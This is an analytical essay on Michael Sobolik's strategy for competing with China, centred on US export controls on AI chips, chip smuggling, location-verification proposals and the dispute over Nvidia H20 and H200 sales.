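# Michael Sobolik on AI Chip Export Controls and US-China Competition

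## Sobolik's career and his strategy for competing with China

Michael Sobolik is an American analyst of US-China relations. He believes that the United States is in a cold war with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which rules the People's Republic of China (PRC), and that Washington should fight it by attacking the party's weak points. He has applied that view to the dispute over export controls on AI chips, the processors that developers use to train and run AI models. Export controls are government rules that forbid companies to sell certain goods or technology abroad, or require a licence to do so. Sobolik wants the United States to deny China advanced AI chips and to enforce the controls strictly. He is a China strategist rather than a semiconductor specialist, and his book and his testimony to Congress apply his strategy to quite different targets.

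### Career

Sobolik earned a master's degree in international affairs at Texas A&M University and worked in the US Senate from 2014 to 2019 as a legislative assistant to Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. He drafted legislation on subjects including China, Russia, Taiwan and missile defence, according to the American Foreign Policy Council (AFPC) profile *Michael Sobolik*. In September 2019 he joined AFPC, a Washington think tank, and later ran its Indo-Pacific Security Program.

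By January 2025 he was hosting events at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in the same city, where AI became one of his regular subjects. Hudson Institute's *Michael Sobolik* lists a white paper on China and robotics from July 2025 and a public discussion of export controls in June 2026 with two Republican legislators, Senator Jim Banks and Representative Brian Mast. It also lists events on malaria, Hong Kong and pharmaceutical supplies, so his China work extends well beyond AI. The Hudson Institute still called him a senior fellow in July 2026, but by late 2026 it listed him as a nonresident senior fellow. It listed no other main job for him, only roles such as contributing writer at The Dispatch, a conservative magazine.

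At the American Foreign Policy Council (AFPC), he also hosted the Great Power Podcast, a show about American foreign policy and rivalry between great powers. In January 2023 he talked with Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, about breaking through Chinese internet censorship. AFPC lists four episodes from 2024, none with a title about chips or AI.

### The Belt and Road as a geopolitical project

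Sobolik's 2024 book, *Countering China's Great Game: A Strategy for American Dominance*, is about the Belt and Road Initiative, which China's leader Xi Jinping launched in 2013. Under the initiative, mostly Chinese-backed loans pay for ports, railways, telecommunications networks and other projects abroad. Roughly 150 of the world's 195 countries have signed memoranda to take part. Sobolik thinks Xi intends to turn the world's strategic orientation away from the United States and toward China, and will accept large financial losses to do it. He therefore thinks commentators are using the wrong measure when they look at the debts and crumbling works and speculate that the initiative is in decline.

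Sobolik's evidence is mostly about how governments behave after they take Belt and Road money. Mark Melton, Hudson's managing editor, gives examples from the book in the Washington Examiner's *U.S.-China relations* (2024). Xi neutralised opposition within the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to China's island-building in the South China Sea after some members received Belt and Road investments. Countries with such projects are also less likely to criticise Beijing's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the western region of Xinjiang. Sobolik reads the slowdown in lending as a second phase, in which Beijing turns old investments into political and military gains. He may be right, but this reading would fit a growing initiative as well as a shrinking one, so his thesis depends on whether the loans changed how governments acted. Governments already friendly to Beijing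 may have been the most eager to sign.

In the book, Sobolik also traces Chinese expansion back to the first emperors and to two ideas, *Zhongguo* (China as the Middle Kingdom, the central power) and *tianxia* (its claim to rule "all under heaven"). He sees the CCP as the latest dynasty to act on them. Francis Sempa, in a favourable review titled *Defeating China's 'Great Game' in Cold War II*, compares this argument with George Kennan's 1947 article on the sources of Soviet conduct. A more critical reviewer, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Review of "Countering China's Great Game"*, complains that Sobolik picks easy opponents, quoting Elon Musk on Chinese history when a better-informed critic would have been a harder test. The complaint is only partly fair, since the book also disputes Henry Kissinger's description of China as a satisfied empire with limited territorial ambitions.

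### Competitive strategy

Sobolik wants Washington to respond to the Belt and Road with what defence planners call a competitive strategy, a plan that directs one's own strengths at a rival's weaknesses to impose costs on the rival. He expects the common proposal of offering poor countries a better deal to fail, because Beijing is willing to spend more than the United States can match.

Sobolik models his strategy on American policy in the last years of the Cold War. American officials suspected that Soviet leaders particularly feared bombers. In the 1980s the Pentagon tested the idea by buying more B-1 bombers than it otherwise would have, and Moscow put resources into new fighters and air-defence missiles that it might have spent on nuclear weapons. Sobolik wants Washington to find what the Chinese Communist Party most fears losing and threaten it, so that Beijing devotes money and attention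 to defence that might otherwise go to, say, preparing to invade Taiwan. The publisher's summary of Tantor's audiobook edition of *Countering China's Great Game* calls the weakness he wants to exploit "imperial overstretch."

An early version of this appears in Sobolik's testimony to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee, *Strengthening the U.S. Ties with Southeast Asia* (2021). ASEAN works by consensus, and Beijing had used its close ties with Cambodia to keep the South China Sea out of the bloc's joint statements. Sobolik proposed that Washington pressure Cambodia by revoking its trade preferences, imposing more sanctions, and making it harder for the Chinese navy to operate from the Cambodian base at Ream. Most of the statement, though, is about American unreliability. He described the exit from Vietnam, the slow help in the Asian financial crisis of 1997, and the weak response to China's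 artificial islands, and urged diplomats to admit these failures.

His second testimony was gentler still. In *Fiscal Year 2023 Budget Request* (2022), for the House Natural Resources Committee, he asked Congress to renew its compacts with three Pacific island states (Palau, Micronesia and the Marshall Islands), which give the United States the right to keep foreign militaries out. American economic aid under the compacts was about to run out, and he warned that China could step in with counteroffers. He also wanted the Marshall Islands to get a good-faith hearing on American nuclear waste. So he doesn't object in principle to paying for influence, at least where the United States already has the advantage. Neither written statement has an argument about chips.

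### Xinjiang and the Great Firewall

*All Roads Leading to Beijing?*, a written statement that Sobolik submitted to the House Select Committee on the CCP on 16 May 2024, gives the clearest short version of his strategy, which has two targets.

The first is Xinjiang, which three of the Belt and Road's six overland routes cross, including the $62 billion corridor to Pakistan's ports. Sobolik argues that this geography, rather than cheap cotton, explains the party's campaign against the Uyghurs, which he calls genocide. In his view, Beijing wants the region pacified because its route to Europe depends on it. He therefore thinks the existing American ban on goods made with Uyghur forced labour misses the point, since even perfect enforcement would not stop freight from crossing the region by rail.

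Sobolik would target the payments for this freight. Section 311 of the Patriot Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, lets the United States cut banks and whole jurisdictions off from the dollar system over money laundering. It has been used against North Korea and terrorist networks. Sobolik proposes a parallel label, a "jurisdiction of primary humanitarian concern." If the United States applied it to Xinjiang, American banks could not serve any entity that assists or profits from commerce there. China could move some of this trade into its own currency, but its partners along the route would still need dollars. Sobolik estimates that the measure could cut half of the Belt and Road in Eurasia off from dollar banking, apparently by counting three of its six routes. He gives no figure for the trade involved or for the losses of third countries such as Kazakhstan and Pakistan, whose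 firms would have to choose between the route and their banks.

The other target is the Great Firewall, China's system of internet censorship. The United States has long helped individual Chinese readers get around it through broadcasters such as Radio Free Asia and software that disguises a user's connection. Sobolik supports that work but points out that the readers take the risk. He wants the United States to attack the censorship system itself, so that the party's programmers have to keep repairing it. He distinguishes between inserting malware into WeChat or Baidu, which ordinary people use, and hacking the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the firewall. He treats censorship as a security matter partly because of the pandemic, and told Fox News that Americans died because Beijing tried to hide the existence of COVID.

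The book deals with the same technology. Reviewers describe a plan to weaken the Great Firewall and so discredit the Digital Silk Road, the part of the Belt and Road through which China exports telecommunications and censorship tools. None of the reviewers mentions chips, and the May 2024 statement contains no argument for chip controls either. Hudson's Senate testimony on AI export controls came two years later from Sobolik's colleague David Feith, in *AI and the American Dream* (2026).

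### The charge of escalation

Cutting off China's land trade and hacking its police ministry would be dangerous, as the reviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations argues forcefully. Nobody knows how Xi would react. Beijing might put more military pressure on American allies in Asia, and with the two governments barely talking, an accident at sea or in the air could escalate. Beijing might also end cooperation on fentanyl, climate change and the spread of dangerous AI; it had already suspended talks on nuclear arms control. And if Washington used all its coercive measures quickly, it would have few left for the next crisis.

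Sobolik anticipated this in the May 2024 statement, where he concedes that some will find his "brinkmanship" destabilising and says that mindless hawkishness is as much a failure of statesmanship as appeasement. But he denies that democracies must make allowances for the CCP's "pathologies," which he says would amount to "strategic codependency." His fuller answer on cooperation, given at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 2021, suggests that joint projects give Beijing leverage. He said that after leaving Afghanistan, Washington depended on China to restrain the Taliban, which limited how hard it could compete.

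The point about leverage is good, but the rest of the reply is weaker because it addresses blame, while the critic asked about consequences. Even if the United States owes Beijing no restraint, it may regret what Beijing does next. Sobolik does predict that a party under pressure at home will turn inward and stagnate, and the B-1 story gives this some support. But buying bombers is much milder than breaking into a ministry's computers. Chip export controls are the obvious choice for a closer test, because Washington has actually tried them on China.

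### AI chips and the controls of 2022 and 2023

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers called parameters, and building or using one consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding such numbers. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images and which do thousands of these operations at once. *Compute* is the usual word for the total calculating power available to a developer.

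Developers use computing power in two ways, for training and for inference. In training, they feed the model data, measure its errors, and adjust its parameters to reduce them, repeating this an enormous number of times. Training a leading model can occupy many thousands of chips for months. Because the chips share one job, they must constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between them matters nearly as much as the speed of each chip. In inference, developers run the finished model to answer requests. A single answer takes little compute, but a popular service answers millions of people all day. A country short of chips must therefore limit the models it trains or how widely it uses them. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, calls computing resources almost certainly the largest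 single advantage that the United States has over China. That makes computing resources an attractive target for anyone who thinks in terms of competitive strategy.

Others worked on chip export controls before Sobolik did, in years when he was testifying about Cambodia and the Marshall Islands. Noah Berman and Eliot Chen of The Wire China, who interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, trace the controls to the first Trump administration's campaign against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The 2019 restrictions did little, because suppliers argued that goods they shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the administration turned to the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made anywhere with American technology. Analysts at a Georgetown University research centre and at a congressional commission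 on AI then worked out how to use such powers against China's chip supply, and several of them joined the Biden administration and put those ideas into practice.

In August 2022 US officials told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it now needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. A general rule followed on 7 October, covering high-performance chips and the equipment to manufacture them. It set a presumption of denial, meaning that officials would reject licence applications by default. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had explained the aim, saying that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible." In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, agreed to adopt similar controls.

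Nvidia soon found a way around the 2022 rule, which restricted a chip only if it combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. The company slowed the links and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. The US government took a year to respond. The Commerce Department wanted to keep allowing a chip roughly equal to the A800, but the White House and three other agencies overruled it. The revised rule of October 2023 banned both chips, dropped link speed as a condition, and extended the controls to the overseas facilities of companies headquartered in China. Nvidia's revenue from China still nearly tripled between 2022 and 2024, although China's share of the company's sales fell from 21 to 13 percent.

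The reviewer's worst case, an attack by Beijing over the chip controls, did not happen. Beijing instead began restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths that American manufacturers depend on, and by 2025 this gave it real leverage. Washington imposed new controls on chip-design software that May in retaliation for a cut in rare earth supplies, then lifted them in July after Beijing agreed to resume some sales. Beijing had looked for an American weak point and pressed on it, which resembles the strategy Sobolik's book recommends.

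## The case for denying China advanced AI chips

Sobolik made his fullest case for chip controls in *Embodied AI*, a July 2025 Hudson Institute white paper that is mostly about humanoid robots, armed robot dogs and the supply of parts such as motors and sensors. The paper covers chips because Sobolik expects the country that wins in AI to dominate the industries that depend on it, including robotics.

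Sobolik argues that AI progress depends on advanced chips, electricity to run data centres, and skilled people to build and train models. The United States leads in chips. Nvidia designs the best ones, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them, and Chinese data centres mostly rely on American designs. Sobolik calls superior computing power America's greatest advantage over China in the AI race. He concludes that Washington should protect it by refusing to sell China the chips, and calls equipping an adversary "an elementary mistake in grand strategy."

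The conclusion also depends on the premise that a lack of chips is what holds China back. If Chinese developers were mainly short of engineers or electricity, denying them chips would matter much less. Sobolik doesn't compare the US and China on electricity or talent, so the argument relies heavily on his evidence about chips.

### How large the American lead is

Sobolik measures the lead by counting data centres. He writes that, as of June 2025, Amazon, Google and Microsoft ran 87 AI data centres, while Tencent, Alibaba and Huawei ran 39. This count treats all sites as equal, though they differ enormously in size. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks computing capacity, and it uses the H100, a chip from 2022, as a common unit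 for adding up different chips.) SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has roughly fourteen times as much.

Estimates of actual compute support Sobolik's case more strongly than his own figures do. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That is a US lead of about seven to one, compared with little more than two to one in the site count. Chinese companies owned an even smaller share, just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* describes that share as falling.

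It is harder to say how much of this gap the controls caused, because American companies also have far more money to spend on chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. They would therefore probably have bought less hardware even in an open market. Sobolik allows for this when he writes that the United States has kept its lead "in part" because of export controls.

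### What DeepSeek showed

His better evidence comes from Chinese executives. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the AI developer DeepSeek, said money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." In 2025 Wang Qi, a vice president at Tencent, said the most severe problem was the limited supply of graphics cards and computing resources. Neither man had an obvious reason to make American policy look effective, though an executive hoping for state support might exaggerate a shortage.

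In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed remarkably well for the small amount of computing power the company said it had used. American technology shares fell sharply. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing Chinese engineers to use chips efficiently, while American engineers had so many that they felt little pressure to do so. Once China could make leading chips itself, which the paper considered inevitable, it would have both the hardware and the better methods.

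Sobolik sees the same company as proof that the controls are having an effect. Both sides assume that Chinese developers were short of chips, but they disagree about what the shortage did. Liang's complaint establishes only the shortage, so it can't settle the argument.

DeepSeek reported training V3, the model from which it developed R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. These were slowed-down chips that Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023, so R1 is weak evidence of what a Chinese developer can do under strict denial. The critic also mentioned suggestions, unsubstantiated at the time, that DeepSeek had more computing power than it disclosed.

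The claim that scarcity helps China has another weakness. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could adopt them and run them on many more chips. An efficiency gain that everyone shares does not change the gap in compute. Scarcity would give China a relative advantage only if its engineers kept finding methods that their richer rivals could not or would not copy.

Even so, Chinese models have done better than a seven-to-one gap in compute would suggest. In *America's NIMBY Problem with China* (August 2026), Sobolik himself writes that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, proved more capable than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at a fraction of the cost. He attributes this partly to distillation, meaning that Moonshot trained its model on answers from Anthropic's, which he treats as one of several ways around the controls. He may be right, but this limits what denying China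 chips can achieve. A country with few chips can apparently still build models close to the best. The shortage may do more to limit how many people it can serve and whether it is ever first to reach a new level of ability.

### Smuggling and the claim of success

Sobolik calls the controls "largely successful," but in the same memo he says that several administrations have failed to enforce them and that law firms routinely advise clients to break them.

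When he wrote, the evidence of smuggling consisted largely of press reports and arrests. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, compiled reporting from six news outlets that pointed to tens or hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips in 2024. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s.

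Nvidia long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China this way. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he now believed they were. He also discussed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that the US government is investigating for diverting chips to China. Nvidia found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at its data centres, and put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

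Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most careful estimate of the total smuggled, 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through the end of 2025. The median is 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000. The rest is inference about undetected smuggling, which trade records give some support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

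These numbers make Sobolik's two statements compatible, since the controls leaked badly but the American lead survived. If the median is right, and Chinese buyers could not have replaced the smuggled chips, perfect enforcement would have left China with two-thirds of the compute it actually had, a serious loss for Chinese developers. But the smuggled chips made up only about 4 percent of the world total, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts at about 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

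Stopping the smuggling could also make China more likely to cut off supplies of dysprosium, a rare earth used in capacitors for Nvidia's chips. China refines 99.9 percent of the world's dysprosium. Sobolik thinks Beijing can't yet cut off the supply without hurting itself, because Chinese developers depend on smuggled Nvidia chips. If his enforcement plan worked, Beijing would lose that reason for restraint. He urges Washington to build a rare earth supply outside China, and says that several of his other proposals will be hard to carry out without it, but he doesn't discuss how enforcement could increase the risk of a cutoff.

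### Tracking the chips

The memo's main enforcement proposal is location verification, which lets a seller or government check where an exported chip is. Sobolik backed the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton, both Republicans, introduced in 2025. The original bill would have required location verification on advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law.

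The most demanding method uses timed messages, or pings. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less means that the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres of cable away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a chip in Beijing can't pass for one in Singapore unless someone extracts its key. If a chip is cut off from the internet, it can't reply, and officials would know that it was missing but not where it was.

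In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia's own engineers seem to have disagreed. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said that in technical discussions the company's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this," but never put it in writing. His account appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on it. The claim of infeasibility became hard to take seriously at the end of November, when Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track them for US government audits.

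The bill's wording is a bigger problem. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits, so the department need not require pings at all. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that operators who know when auditors are coming can move the chips first, which is why nuclear inspections happen at random or at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the weakness is plain from the bill's text.

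The commercial worry is that foreign buyers will distrust a chip that reports its location and buy from someone else. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the location check does not enable government surveillance and would increase exports. It argues that officials could approve sales they must now refuse for fear of diversion. Whether exports would increase depends on whether officials would use the tracking to approve more sales. Sobolik wants the tracking in order to catch smugglers.

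As of 4 December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who had to approve, did so on 3 December. Two related bills are going with it: the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking machines.

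### Penalties, partners and the cloud

Tracking can locate a diverted chip but doesn't punish anyone, so Sobolik also proposes financial sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions programmes. A company that diverted chips could lose its access to dollar banking, whereas it might treat a fine as a business expense. He wanted to use the same kind of pressure on freight through Xinjiang. The threat of sanctions would frighten a bank or a large server maker, but a shell company set up for one smuggling deal has little to lose. The threat therefore works only if investigators can trace the deal to an established firm, which they sometimes can. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro in March 2026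 for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, a week before the House committee approved the Chip Security Act.

Sobolik also worries about chips that Washington deliberately sends abroad. In 2025 the Trump administration agreed to a huge data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in exchange for Emirati investment in the United States. Sobolik points out that the UAE approved a Chinese military facility at its Khalifa port in 2021, and that Emirati companies have shown interest in Chinese police robots. He expects such countries to want both American computing power and Chinese machines. He asks US officials to make sure that partners don't let Chinese entities use or steal the chips, but he doesn't say how. The obvious way would be to restrict who may rent the chips and who may enter the building as conditions of the export licence, and to inspect for compliance.

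However, Chinese developers can rent chips over the internet from data centres in other countries. Location verification won't prevent this, because the chips are where they should be. At the December hearing, Senator Scott described reports of Chinese developers renting chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his August 2026 article, Sobolik called for cutting off Chinese AI laboratories from American cloud services and closing loopholes that let subsidiaries of sanctioned Chinese companies use American compute. In practice, cloud companies would have to find out who their customers are and who owns them, and turn some away.

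This loophole could be larger than smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026) estimates that Chinese companies could be using 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents remotely. The bottom of that range roughly equals the median estimate for smuggling, and the top is more than four times all the compute inside China. The range is so wide mostly because cloud providers don't publish the figure. Renting is less dangerous than smuggling in one respect, because the provider can switch the service off, although a laboratory keeps any model it has already trained.

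The Trump administration has begun to act on this. On 16 November 2026 it announced new restrictions on overseas data centres, which PBS News' *U.S. works to close loophole that let China access advanced AI chips* (2026) described as a further limit on China's access to advanced chips. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project and opposes the controls, argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that controls on compute can't work without extending to more and more of the digital economy. Sobolik's own proposals support this argument to some extent. In 2025 they concerned exported hardware and the partners who received it, and a year later they covered the customer lists of cloud companies.

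### China's own chips

Mueller's main argument is that when Washington refuses to sell chips, Chinese companies turn to local suppliers, and the United States ends up building the rival it fears. He points to a $47 billion state semiconductor fund that Beijing launched in May 2024, and to Beijing's efforts to discourage its companies from buying Nvidia chips. But those efforts also weaken his case, because if Beijing wants its companies off Nvidia's chips even when they are for sale, ending the controls would not stop the switch to local suppliers.

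China's substitutes for American chips are still weak. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which is four years old. In total computing power, Huawei's output would equal about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much.

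Huawei's worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Much of its production so far has depended on memory from South Korea, some stockpiled and some smuggled. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output might stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei also depends on a Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, that cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. As a result, SMIC fits about half as many transistors as TSMC in the same area. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

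Chinese developers are nevertheless starting to use domestic chips. Of the models in CNAS's survey built exclusively in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips. More recently, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. The software for Chinese chips is still unstable and badly documented, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that developers will still prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

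The case for the controls depends on whether they slow China down more than they speed up its substitutes, and for now they fairly clearly do. Suppose China could buy freely from Nvidia and took a tenth of its 2026 output, a smaller share than the 13 percent of Nvidia's sales that China accounted for in 2024. That would be 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times everything Huawei is expected to make. Even if Huawei's entire output existed only because of the controls, they would still deprive China of more compute than they created. Other Chinese chipmakers would have to outproduce Huawei to reverse this result.

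Much of this depends on the controls on machines and memory, which Sobolik's 2025 memo barely covers. Refusing to sell chips to China gives Huawei customers, but Huawei can't make enough chips to serve them if it is also denied lithography machines. The MATCH Act would tighten the controls on those machines, at some cost to the Dutch company ASML, which expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China.

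After 2030 the balance is much less certain. Chinese memory production is growing quickly, and Huawei plans to stack its circuits vertically to make up for SMIC's limits. If Mueller is right, the United States will gain several years of advantage but then face a stronger, independent Chinese chip industry. Sobolik can accept that trade-off because he expects whoever wins the AI race to dominate the industries that follow. People who doubt that a few years' lead would decide so much have less reason to accept it.

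## The dispute over selling Nvidia's H20 and H200 to China

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the October 2023 rule banned its earlier slowed-down chips. The H20 did arithmetic slowly enough to stay under the new limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China, telling Nvidia that the chip would need a licence "for the indefinite future" because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Sobolik wanted this policy, which lasted about three months.

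### From the H20 to the H200

In July 2025 the administration promised to license the H20 again. On 11 August Trump confirmed that the government would in return receive 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China. AMD, a smaller American chipmaker, accepted a similar deal. Sobolik pointed out that month in The Dispatch's *America Hands China an AI Advantage* that the administration had published an AI strategy calling for stronger export controls less than three weeks before Trump confirmed the deal.

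On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, with the government taking 25 percent. The H200 was the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for export to China, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025).

The Commerce Department issued the detailed rule on 13 January 2026. Officials had been rejecting applications to export these chips by default and would now judge them case by case. Chinese buyers must screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). The rule also capped sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites a CNAS estimate that Nvidia had by then sold perhaps 2 million H200s in the United States. On that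 estimate, the cap allowed sales of roughly 1 million to China.

Testing in the United States also helped with a legal problem. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and critics had said the 15 percent share looked like one. Because the H200 is made in Taiwan, the government can charge its 25 percent share as an import tariff when the chips arrive for testing.

### How many chips China accepted

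American officials then approved far more chips than China took. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress there had been only "minimal exports" of H200s, AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. By August ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, had each received about 10,000, though Washington had cleared each to buy up to 100,000. Beijing wanted the rest kept outside the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers, and regulators told the companies they could ship them to Hong Kong, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

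On 19 November, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to make the licence records public. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The department gave those approvals within six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

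By then Nvidia had stopped shipping. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts on 17 November that in the latest quarter the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and H200. Its forecast included no more such sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At a rough guess of $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would have bought about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

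### The case for selling

Huang told Trump that the controls had failed and that selling chips would keep China dependent on American technology. The argument is partly about software. Engineers write AI programs with Nvidia's tools, and moving a program to a Huawei chip takes time and often breaks it. As long as Chinese engineers keep using Nvidia, Huawei has fewer users to find its bugs and build tools for its chips.

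David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made a broader version of this argument. He judged export controls by whether they helped the "American tech stack," meaning American chips and the software and models that run on them, dominate world markets. He feared that in five years much of the developing world would be running DeepSeek's models on Huawei's hardware, according to CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*.

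Supporters of sales, including the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, also argue that American chipmakers fund their research from sales, so losing the Chinese market would reduce that research. The Washington Examiner's *Say no to veto* makes the same argument and adds that a ban would further Beijing's own aim, because Chinese regulators already discourage companies from buying foreign chips. On this view, each sale by Nvidia also takes revenue from Huawei.

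The claim about Huawei's revenue is the weakest of these, at least for now. Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand. If it can sell every chip it makes, H200 sales to Chinese companies barely affect its revenue, and China ends up with both companies' chips. Nvidia's sales to China would start to hurt Huawei only once Huawei had chips it couldn't sell.

Sobolik answered the dependence argument in July 2025 with *Giving China Chips Derails Trump Decoupling*, a reply to a Wall Street Journal op-ed by the entrepreneur Aaron Ginn. He wrote that American companies had accused Chinese firms of stealing their technology in telecommunications, self-driving cars, cranes and semiconductors, and that the Chinese firms then sold their versions abroad at below-market prices, leaving the United States as the dependent party. This history is a fair warning about trade with China in general,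 but it applies poorly to finished chips. Huawei is stuck on manufacturing, and it wouldn't learn how to manufacture an H200 by owning one.

### How good the chips are

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, and Huang told Trump it was obsolete. Sobolik replied in The Dispatch that the H20 was Nvidia's most powerful chip for inference and outclassed the H100, which Washington had banned. He was right that it outclassed the H100, at least for one important part of inference.

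A language model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time. For each fragment, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. If a model's parameters take up 70 gigabytes, the H20 can read them all about 57 times a second, because its memory delivers 4 terabytes a second by Nvidia's published specifications. The H100 can read them about 48 times a second and the H200 about 69. These rates are roughly the maximum number of fragments per second that each chip can write for a single user.

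The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many people at once, because it can then read the parameters once for all of them, and arithmetic speed becomes the limit. The H20 was also never Nvidia's best chip for inference, since the H200 beats it on both memory and arithmetic. In 2026 Sobolik quoted Huang calling the newer Blackwell chips "the king of inference today."

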